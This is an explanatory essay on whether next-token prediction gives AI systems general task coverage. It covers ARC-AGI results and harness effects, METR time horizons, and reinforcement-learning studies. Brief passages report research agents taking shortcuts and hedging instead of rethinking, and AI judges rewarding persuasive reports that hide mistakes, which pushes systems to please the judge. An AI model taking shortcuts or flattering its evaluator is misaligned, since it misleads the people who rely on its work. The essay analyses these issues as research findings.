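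Even perfect agreement would only cover objects and scenes, but the manifold argument requires a map of tasks. A shared description of the world should make transfer easier, because a skill learned from pictures could then use facts learned from text. Wu and colleagues' results suggest this happens for some spatial tasks, but they don't show that the two kinds of data produce a common map.

### What recordings leave out

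Tong and colleagues describe text as "a lossy compression of reality" and expect developers to run out of good text. They see video as the obvious next source of data. But video doesn't record the actions a robot needs to learn. It shows a potter's hands but not how hard they press, and the potter may be unable to describe the pressure. Reed and colleagues point out that no control dataset exists on the scale of the web. Of the roughly 1.5 trillion tokens in the control data for their model Gato, only 980 million came from a real robot. Most of the rest came from simulations, where other programs had first learned the tasks. For those tasks, premise 6 was true only because someone had already solved them and recorded the solutions.

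Other records exist but never reach a training set, because companies and households keep them private. Failures are also missing, because people usually publish the recipe that worked and leave out the attempts that didn't. Gato's developers also filtered out poor attempts. Filtering makes sense for a system that imitates, since it would otherwise imitate the failures, but it also removes much of the evidence about how things go wrong and how to recover.

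Repeating existing recordings helps only briefly. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a second pass over the same pictures is worth 63% as much as new data, a third pass 23% and a fifth only 3%. Repeated audio lost value more slowly, but even endless repetition was worth less than two extra passes over new audio.

Some information is also missing from each recording on its own. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) showed this with pictures of four digits and audio clips of four spoken digits. One task was to add the last digit in the picture to the last digit in the clip and give the final digit of the sum. Neither the picture nor the clip alone gives any information about the answer. The models learned the task only from examples that paired a picture with a clip, and no number of separate pictures and clips could replace those pairs.

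The models also improved only after seeing a minimum number of paired examples. In one setting, the minimum was about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 exposures, counting repeats. Ma and Narayanan used small classifiers, so these figures don't carry over to large sequence models, but the reasoning does. If a task depends on both how an object looks and how it feels, a model may not learn it from large collections of video and of touch data unless the two were recorded together.

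### Predicting an expert is different from acting

Even a complete record of what experts did can mislead a model that has to act for itself. Suppose one of a plant's two pumps is faulty, and it is equally likely to be A or B. Technicians run a test, replace the faulty pump and restart the plant. The log records the replacement and the restart but not the test result.

A model trained on the log can't tell which pump to replace, so it picks A with a probability of 50%. In the log, replacing A always meant that A had been faulty and that a restart was safe, so the model predicts a restart as the next action and restarts the plant. But the model chose A by guessing, and half the time the faulty pump is B, which is still running.

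The error comes from treating one's own action as evidence. Let $z$ be the hidden fact about which pump is faulty, and let $a$ be the replacement. For a technician's action, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(z\mid a)=\frac{p(z)\,p(a\mid z)}{p(a)}$$

Here, this is 100% for pump A once a technician has replaced A. If the model chose $a$ without knowing $z$, the correct probability is still $p(z)$, or 50%. A longer log of the same kind doesn't help, because in every entry the technician's action depends on what the technician knew. Even the best possible predictor of the log would make this mistake.

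Reed and colleagues call this problem self-delusion, following earlier work by Ortega and others. A model can start doing the wrong task because its own first actions resemble those of an expert doing that task. Putting a successful demonstration in Gato's prompt reduces this risk by showing which task the expert had in mind. Adding the test results to the log would likewise solve the problem with the pumps. Another remedy, which Reed and colleagues didn't try, is to let the model act during training and have an expert correct it immediately.

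Prediction can still teach a model what actions cause if the recordings include the consequences and the model has to predict them. Gato was not trained to predict them, because its loss left out the observations that followed each action. Tong and colleagues gave their model a view of a place and a movement written as text, and trained it to produce the next view. They report that this ability transferred mainly from general training on data such as video, and that recordings of navigation contributed much less.

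The range of actions in its recordings still limits how reliable such a model can be. Careful drivers produce thousands of hours of video of cars staying in their lanes, but almost none showing how a particular car handles after a sharp turn on ice. To choose between braking and steering in that situation, a model needs examples of both, and it may have to get them by acting and recording the results itself.

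## What frontier systems show on unfamiliar tasks

Frontier systems, the most capable models that developers offer, go through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. They also reason at length and often use tools before answering, so their successes on new tasks don't show what prediction alone achieves. Their failures are better evidence, because a system that fails with all this help would probably also have failed with prediction alone, unless the later training weakened the system or the test left out something it needed.

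### Puzzles built to be new

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 so that memory would help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in all the closed shapes. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules need only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, uses the same format. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

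These puzzles allow a rough comparison of models with and without reasoning training. On the first set, models without it scored poorly even as developers scaled up pretraining, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest such models still did in March 2026. Scores improved substantially with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long reasoning before answering.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "base LLM" for any general-purpose model that answers in one go, which can include chatbots with other post-training. The reasoning models also write far more before they answer, so the base models' poor scores may be partly due to the limits of answering in one go, rather than the lack of a skill that prediction could teach.

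Reasoning models also did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%. By December, ARC Prize listed 37.6% for the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the same figure.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, called ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation says humans can solve all the games, meaning at least two of the ten untrained people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't mean a typical person would finish them all.

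The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a middle-ranked person among those who finished a level took $h$ actions and the AI system took $a$, its score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Testers stop it at five times as many, where it would get 4%. Later levels count for more, so the first of five levels is worth only a fifteenth of a game.

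The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system could score about that much by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 games used to test commercial models and failing everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

### One model, two scores

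That software, called a harness, shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. A second harness used OpenAI's features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations, and with it Astra scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with the second harness also needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

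GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%, not the 99.9% that reports often set beside it. Sol also does better with more memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes for that model, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the resulting score as 38.3%. If the score tripled, it started at about 13%, not 7.8%, so the 7.8% and 38.3% probably come from different runs or different sets of games.

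Part of the apparent lack of ability was therefore a lack of memory. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the reason with a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

ARC Prize also ran Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none". It scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the other harness. This setting changes how the finished model runs, not how OpenAI trained it, so these scores don't measure prediction alone. More effort didn't always raise the score. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on low effort, about half its score on none.

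Astra's notes from the games are some of the best evidence that it was doing more than recalling solutions. It wrote down objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own. When ARC Prize used a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added rules for combat, then a model of the moving guards. It also wrote a second program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra combined known techniques into a program for a game it had not seen before, though it got immediate feedback on each guess.

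It used actions efficiently but was expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Practice on similar puzzles

A private test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop a developer from training the model on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this for the first two versions of the benchmark. A model generates new puzzles in the same format and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, which the foundation calls "a dense sampling of the task space". A model trained on enough of them would hardly need to adapt to anything new during the test.

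The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or said which colours the numbers represented. This shows that the model had trained on ARC material. Training on the public puzzles would be enough to explain this, so it isn't evidence that the private ones leaked or that anyone generated millions of copies.

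If the foundation is right, the manifold argument has held in one small domain, but only because developers generated enough training examples to cover it. They could do so because a program can invent ARC puzzles and check the answers, which isn't possible for most of the tasks people care about.

The foundation tried to make practice less useful for ARC-AGI-3. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are harder and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation also tested whether two games were too alike by writing one program that solves both. If that program is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably have too much in common. This limit is lenient, because two games could share much of their solutions and still count as different.

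Opus 5 made the first big jump on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic developed it after the format became public. ARC Prize attributed its lead to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports evidence that the gain was narrower, based on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, in a statistical tie with two other models, and improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Its output included the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but his test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

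Astra came even later, so practice may have helped it too. Its scores are good evidence that it can work out new games of this kind, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of new task. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most other problems.

### Paid work and long tasks

Tests on paid work cover more of what people want from these systems. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals compare a model's work with a person's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses whole freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans, and measures whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat the professionals on nearly half of the GDPval tasks,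 while the best agent completed under 3% of the freelance projects acceptably.

Developers have since replaced those models, so neither figure describes current systems. The gap still matters because the two tests came out within weeks of each other and both were meant to measure paid work. GDPval gives the model a well-specified task and the files it needs. A freelance project can take much longer and involve several kinds of file, so there are more ways to fail. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), so its success at games can't be compared with its performance on OpenAI's own test of work.

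METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon, and counts length as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, before a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is also a poor measure of breadth, since most of METR's tasks involve software, and a 50% success rate is lower than most employers would accept.

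### Two rejected papers

Research is harder to test because a new question has no known answer to grade against. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

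The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had trouble deciding what to try and when to stop. Both began with sensible hypotheses, close to those the authors had started from, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later pointed out, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

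Twelve collaborators had predicted beforehand, with a median estimate of 30%, how likely the agent was to produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. Their predictions about its weaknesses were more accurate. Most expected it to lack creativity and judgment, and ten of the twelve expected it to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

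Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They have not yet reported on newer models. Opus 4.8 scored only about 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so we can't predict from its failure at research how Astra would do on the same questions.

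### Uneven ability

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is hard to predict. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, was struck that a model capable of work on open mathematical problems solved so few games that ordinary people find easy. ARC Prize's scores show the same unevenness between two tests from one organisation:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |
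| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, so memory may account for some of the difference. Even so, a model that does well on the puzzles won't necessarily do well on the games.

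Optimists expect the gaps to close as coverage grows, and the record of forecasts favours them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, cited scores below 20% on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. Opus 4.5 had already scored above 20%, and GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 were above 90% by the end of July. Alberto remarked in July that, by simple extrapolation, ARC-AGI-3 would be solved by the end of the year. GPT-6.2 was listed at 100% on it in November.

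Sceptics think generalisation is still weak and that developers close each gap by targeting it specifically. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a domain if pretraining covered it well enough and answers can be checked exactly. It claims that people aren't bound by domain knowledge in this way. That contrast is too strong, since someone who knows no chemistry can't plan a synthesis either. But the second condition fits the research experiment well, because an agent gets an error message when its code crashes but not when its research question is dull.

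Both sides can explain a rising score on a famous test, but they predict different results on tests nobody has trained for. If general ability is growing, a model that improves at ARC games should improve by a similar amount on unfamiliar games in a different style, and somewhat at judging research. If developers are mainly filling gaps in training, the improvement should shrink as tasks become less like the training tasks. The Witness result fits the sceptics' view better, but it concerns one model and one small set of games.

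New benchmarks on which every model starts near zero show that gaps remain, but not how common they are. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its benchmark series as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who search for such tasks will find some as long as any exist, whether they make up half of all tasks or one in a thousand.

### Measuring task coverage

To estimate that share, researchers would need a sampling frame, which is a list or a procedure from which they can draw tasks at random. Task coverage is then

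$$C=\sum_t w_t\,p_t$$

where $p_t$ is 1 if the system does task $t$ to the required standard and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. The weights can matter more than the model. Suppose a company has 90 tasks that take an hour each and 10 that take 90 hours each, and a system can do only the short ones. Its coverage is 90% if every task counts equally, but 9% if every hour of work does.

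If a system passes 300 out of 300 randomly chosen tasks, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in the sampling frame. A sample of two is much less informative. Even if Kirgis and colleagues had drawn their two questions at random from all research questions, two failures would still be compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%.

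The standard for success must be set before the test and suit how the system will be used. ARC-AGI-3 measures the number of actions but not cost, METR accepts a 50% success rate, and a conference paper must contribute something new. A system could meet any one of these standards and fail the others on the same task.

Testers would need to keep whole kinds of task secret, not just the answers, because developers who know the format can practise on imitations. They would also need to replace those kinds of task after use. Unpublished research is a good source, because scientists keep producing more of it. None of the existing tests meets all these requirements. The ARC games are secret and have a clear standard, but they aren't a sample of any wider set of tasks. GDPval starts from a list of occupations, but includes only tasks that can be done on a computer. The research experiment used secret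 questions and expert graders, but it had only two graders.

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure the whole system. To find out what next-token prediction contributed, researchers would have to give the same secret tasks to the version of the model from before post-training, with enough examples in the prompt to make each task clear and the same room to write out its steps.

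## What general task coverage would need

Researchers have proposed several additions to next-token prediction, and developers already use some of them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can make rare correct answers common, and more training environments can supply tasks missing from existing data. Search, lasting memory and exploration are meant to help the system handle tasks nobody prepared it for.

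### A good answer has to come up before training can reward it

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. Mathematics and coding suit this method because their answers are easy to check.

If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct is

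$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers average the chance that at least one of several tries is correct over a set of problems. Suppose the chance $p$ of a correct answer on a single try is one in 10,000. With 64 tries, the model has about a 0.6% chance of finding a correct answer, and it would need about 6,900 tries for an even chance. When all 64 answers are wrong, they get the same score. As *TailSFT* (2026) points out, that prompt then contributes nothing to the training update, although practice on easier prompts may still help the model solve the harder one.

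Response coverage is the probability that a model gives to good answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by the average number of tries a model needs to produce one of the best answers:

$$\mathcal C=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)$ is the probability of a best answer to prompt $x$, and a smaller $\mathcal C$ is better. If a model solves one problem half the time and another once in 10,000 tries, its average accuracy is about 25%, but $\mathcal C$ is 5,001, almost all of it from the harder problem.

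Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that next-token prediction is good at producing this kind of coverage. They count an answer from the training distribution as missed if the model makes it at least $N$ times less likely than the distribution does. For example, an answer with a probability of 20% in the data and 0.1% in the model is 200 times less likely under the model, so it counts as missed for $N=100$ but not for $N=1{,}000$. They proved that a low share of missed answers is necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes about $N$ attempts and a checker picks the best.

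The average loss is a poor guide to this share. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens. The simplest bound then needs an $N$ of about 7 × 10<sup>43</sup> to guarantee that the model misses at most 10% of answers. Chen and colleagues proved that the best-fitting model does far better than this bound suggests, because a small share of badly predicted answers can add a great deal to the loss. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, the excess loss grew with the length of the answer, but the share of missed answers didn't. Sometimes coverage got worse during training even as the loss kept falling.

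Their guarantee is relative to the data. If good answers to a task are practically absent from the training distribution, a model that matches the distribution perfectly won't produce them. Response coverage therefore depends on premise 6, that recorded data cover the tasks that matter.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 tries. During one training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256,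 the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce. Six algorithms gave similar results. Training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning did expand the range of problems it could solve, because the solutions came from outside the small model.

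A model with enough tries can get the right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly. They found the same pattern in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

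The best-known reply is ProRL, a method from Nvidia that trains for much longer. Its developers reported that it expanded what a model could do on puzzles where the base model was weak. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the resulting models with up to 16,384 tries per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version succeeded 96% of the time with one try, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries.

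Some of these gains and losses must be luck. If two models each have a one in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each try, and each gets 8,192 tries, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them solves it. But such luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the difference between 48 and 175. The competition results are weaker evidence. With 8,192 tries, the base model solved three more of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 than ProRL's first version did, but random guessing would find almost every answer in that many tries.

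### When training does reach new solutions

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a stronger reply in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for a puzzle game in which factories sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A model with four billion parameters solved none of their 100 test problems in 128 tries at each, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as one would expect.

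The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. With this reward alone, training stalled with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They next used partial credit as a warm-up before rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then improved suddenly and eventually solved every test problem. This is a real gain at any practical number of tries, but it required a reward that could guide the model before it had solved anything.

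In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting probability directly. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, with no partial credit. A model that initially produced the quotation 3.5% of the time did so 99.9% of the time after training. One that started at 0.3% reached only 0.7%, and models that started at zero stayed there.

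Reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on one AIME problem from 3.9% to 92.2% when the reward gave partial credit for five intermediate results, but only to 10.2% when it counted only the final answer. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour. But the model had solved the problem in about five of 128 tries before training, and the researchers tested it only on the problem they trained it on. They also had to know the solution to write the partial-credit reward.

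A model that has learned individual skills won't necessarily find how to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qu then used reinforcement learning to train the models on sequences of two to four operations. The table gives a 1.7-billion-parameter model's results on new sequences.

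| Training before reinforcement learning | One try, before → after | 64 tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model in the second row performed each individual operation perfectly but learned nothing, because it never produced a complete solution that training could reward. A different model with the same preparation solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and those successes were enough for training to raise its success rate to 47.6% with one try.

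Two papers report different results on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. Yuan and others (2025) found that it could. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless the model had first seen some combined examples. Both results would make sense if Yuan's model occasionally found a combination by itself.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with full control over the training data. They pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that size raised the share solved in one try, but not the share solved at least once in 128 tries (pass@128). Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, also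 raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

The difference between sharpening and learning is also less clear on long problems. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 tries. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this improvement counts as a new capability even if every step was familiar, and it surely does for a user who needs the answer.

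Response coverage is necessary for this kind of training, but not always sufficient. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports problems that models fail to learn even when they produce correct answers and are rewarded for them.

### How training can lose the best answer

Reinforcement learning can also reduce coverage while the average reward rises. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1 point, 10% of the time, a nearly equal answer, worth 0.9, 70% of the time, and a useless one the rest of the time. Each answer has a score that determines its probability. Under the simplest training rule, that score changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average. The 0.9-point answer's score rises much faster because that answer is so common, and the best answer's probability falls.

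Huang and colleagues proved that this can continue until the best answer has become exponentially rare, after which training takes exponentially long to recover. Their example starts with a model that gives the best answer at least one time in six. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from the base model, but this doesn't prevent the problem. Huang and colleagues solve it by measuring the penalty from a recent version of the model and updating that version from time to time. The model then moves in small steps that preserve the best answer.

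With one prompt and only right or wrong answers, this can't happen, because the average reward is the probability of a correct answer. So the proof doesn't directly explain what Yue and colleagues saw. ProRL already used such resets, and its models still lost more solvable questions than they gained. The theorem protects good answers only for the training prompts.

### More training environments

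Developers can also build more environments for a model to practise in. A coding environment, for example, might contain a broken program, the tools to edit it and a set of tests. If developers build enough environments, they can cover tasks that people never recorded. How many they need depends on how well the skills learned in one environment transfer to other tasks.

Training on combinations of familiar tasks often helps a model with harder combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. Training on separate skills is less useful. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional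 Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills helps less with combined tasks. A developer with a limited budget should therefore favour training on combined tasks.

Transfer is weakest when a problem needs a new strategy. *OMEGA* reports accuracy near zero in most such tests, even after reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues found something similar with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their models handled denser collisions and new combinations of moving parts, but did poorly when a special starting position required a different approach.

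An unfamiliar setting can also be an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same arithmetic problems as stories about zoos or schools, and varied how often one setting occurred in pretraining. Later practice in that setting failed when it had made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but worked at 1%, even for the hardest problems. At most 100 settings can each make up 1% of a training set, but 1% is probably not a general threshold, since large models in other experiments learned far rarer tasks.

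Developers also have to check that an environment taught the skill. Clay and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that gave a Qwen model random rewards for its answers to a narrow set of mathematics problems. The model's scores still rose, because training reinforced answers it already tended to give. When they gave OLMo random rewards on a narrow set, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the environment taught the skill, unless developers also train the same model with random rewards and its score doesn't rise.

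The largest uncertainty is whether practice on checkable tasks improves work that no program can check, such as choosing a research question or advising a grieving client. All these experiments used test problems with definite answers, so they can't answer this question. Careful planning and checking one's own work should help on both kinds of task. Good taste may not transfer, because an elegant program and an ugly one get the same reward if both pass the tests.

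Developers can instead ask people or another model to score uncheckable work. This provides a reward, but it also encourages the system to please the judge. A persuasive report with a hidden mistake may score higher than a correct one that states its uncertainty. To measure how well training on mathematics and code transfers to other work, researchers could train one copy of a model only on those subjects, then have experts compare its essays and research plans with the original's, without knowing which model wrote which.

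### Search and training at test time

Search uses more computation on each problem instead of changing the model. In its simplest form, the model writes many answers and a checker picks the best. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, the model needs to write about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including a correct one. Like reinforcement learning, this method is limited by response coverage, and it has to repeat the computation for every new problem.

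Search takes far fewer attempts when each step is checked. If a solution has ten steps and each succeeds 40% of the time, sampling whole solutions takes nearly 10,000 attempts on average, but checking each step reduces this to about 25 attempts at single steps. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related result for training. In the worst case, the number of scored answers needed to improve much on the base model grows exponentially with answer length, but scoring after each token can avoid that growth.

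A checker that can judge each step is available for formal proofs and some programs. In most work, such as writing a business plan, a person can't tell whether an early decision was right until much later.

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for each problem. If a puzzle comes with three solved examples, a program can hide one, train the model to produce it from the other two, and repeat with rotated or recoloured copies. The model then attempts the real question, and the system discards the weight changes. Akyürek and others (2024) used this method on ARC puzzles and reported up to six times the accuracy of fine-tuned models without it.

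This helps where a prompt alone may not be enough, since the model can adjust its procedure as well as read the examples. But it needs examples with known answers, and many rules can fit a handful of examples. In ARC, rotating and recolouring the examples can produce more of them, because these changes usually preserve the kind of rule involved. A lawyer with three sample contracts has no equally safe way to make hundreds more.

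### Memory that lasts

A model with fixed weights starts each new conversation with the same knowledge. An employee who reads or hears 9,000 words an hour for 2,000 working hours a year would take in 18 million words, or roughly 24 million tokens. A prompt of a million tokens could hold about 4% of that.

One solution is to let the system keep notes and look them up. This needs no further training, and a user can read and correct the notes. Better memory between moves made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra on the ARC games. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preference for short reports. They work less well for what an editor learns from a thousand manuscripts, which the editor may be unable to put into words.

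Continual learning keeps updating the weights after release. The main objection is forgetting, because an update that helps with one task can damage an ability that no current example tests. Valid rewards and a penalty against drifting too far may not prevent this, since ProRL's second version was trained with both and still lost 175 questions.

To protect old skills while a model learns new ones, developers can mix old examples with new ones, put new skills in separate adapters, or limit how far the weights move. Rehearsing old examples takes more computation as they accumulate. With separate adapters, what the model learns in one may not improve another. Strict limits on weight changes also restrict how much the model can learn. After months of updates, safety test results for the released version may no longer apply.

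### Exploration beyond the record

Some knowledge is missing from the training data because nobody has done the experiment. A system can fill that gap only by acting, observing the result and learning from it. Reinforcement learning has done this in Go, where programs found strong strategies that people had not taught them. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won.

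Language offers many more choices at each step. If a new idea takes 20 tokens and a model gives each of them a probability of 1%, the whole sequence has a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup>, so random sampling will never find it. Yue and colleagues suggest that weak exploration and too little interaction with an environment may explain why the training they studied didn't produce new reasoning.

Partial credit makes exploration easier, as the robot-factory puzzles showed, but it can also lead to near misses. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for how closely their output matched the film quotation, letter by letter. This helped a model that rarely produced the quotation, but a model that already produced it fairly often learned less than with a strict reward, probably because an almost correct quotation earned nearly the full reward.

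Real experiments are also slow. At Sun and colleagues' usual settings, the model wrote 768 programs per training step, so the 450 steps before its breakthrough took about 350,000 attempts. A computer can test that many short programs, but a laboratory running one experiment a day would need almost 950 years. Exploration outside computers therefore requires either much better guesses or a simulator accurate enough to replace most of the experiments. Some experiments are also too dangerous to try at random.

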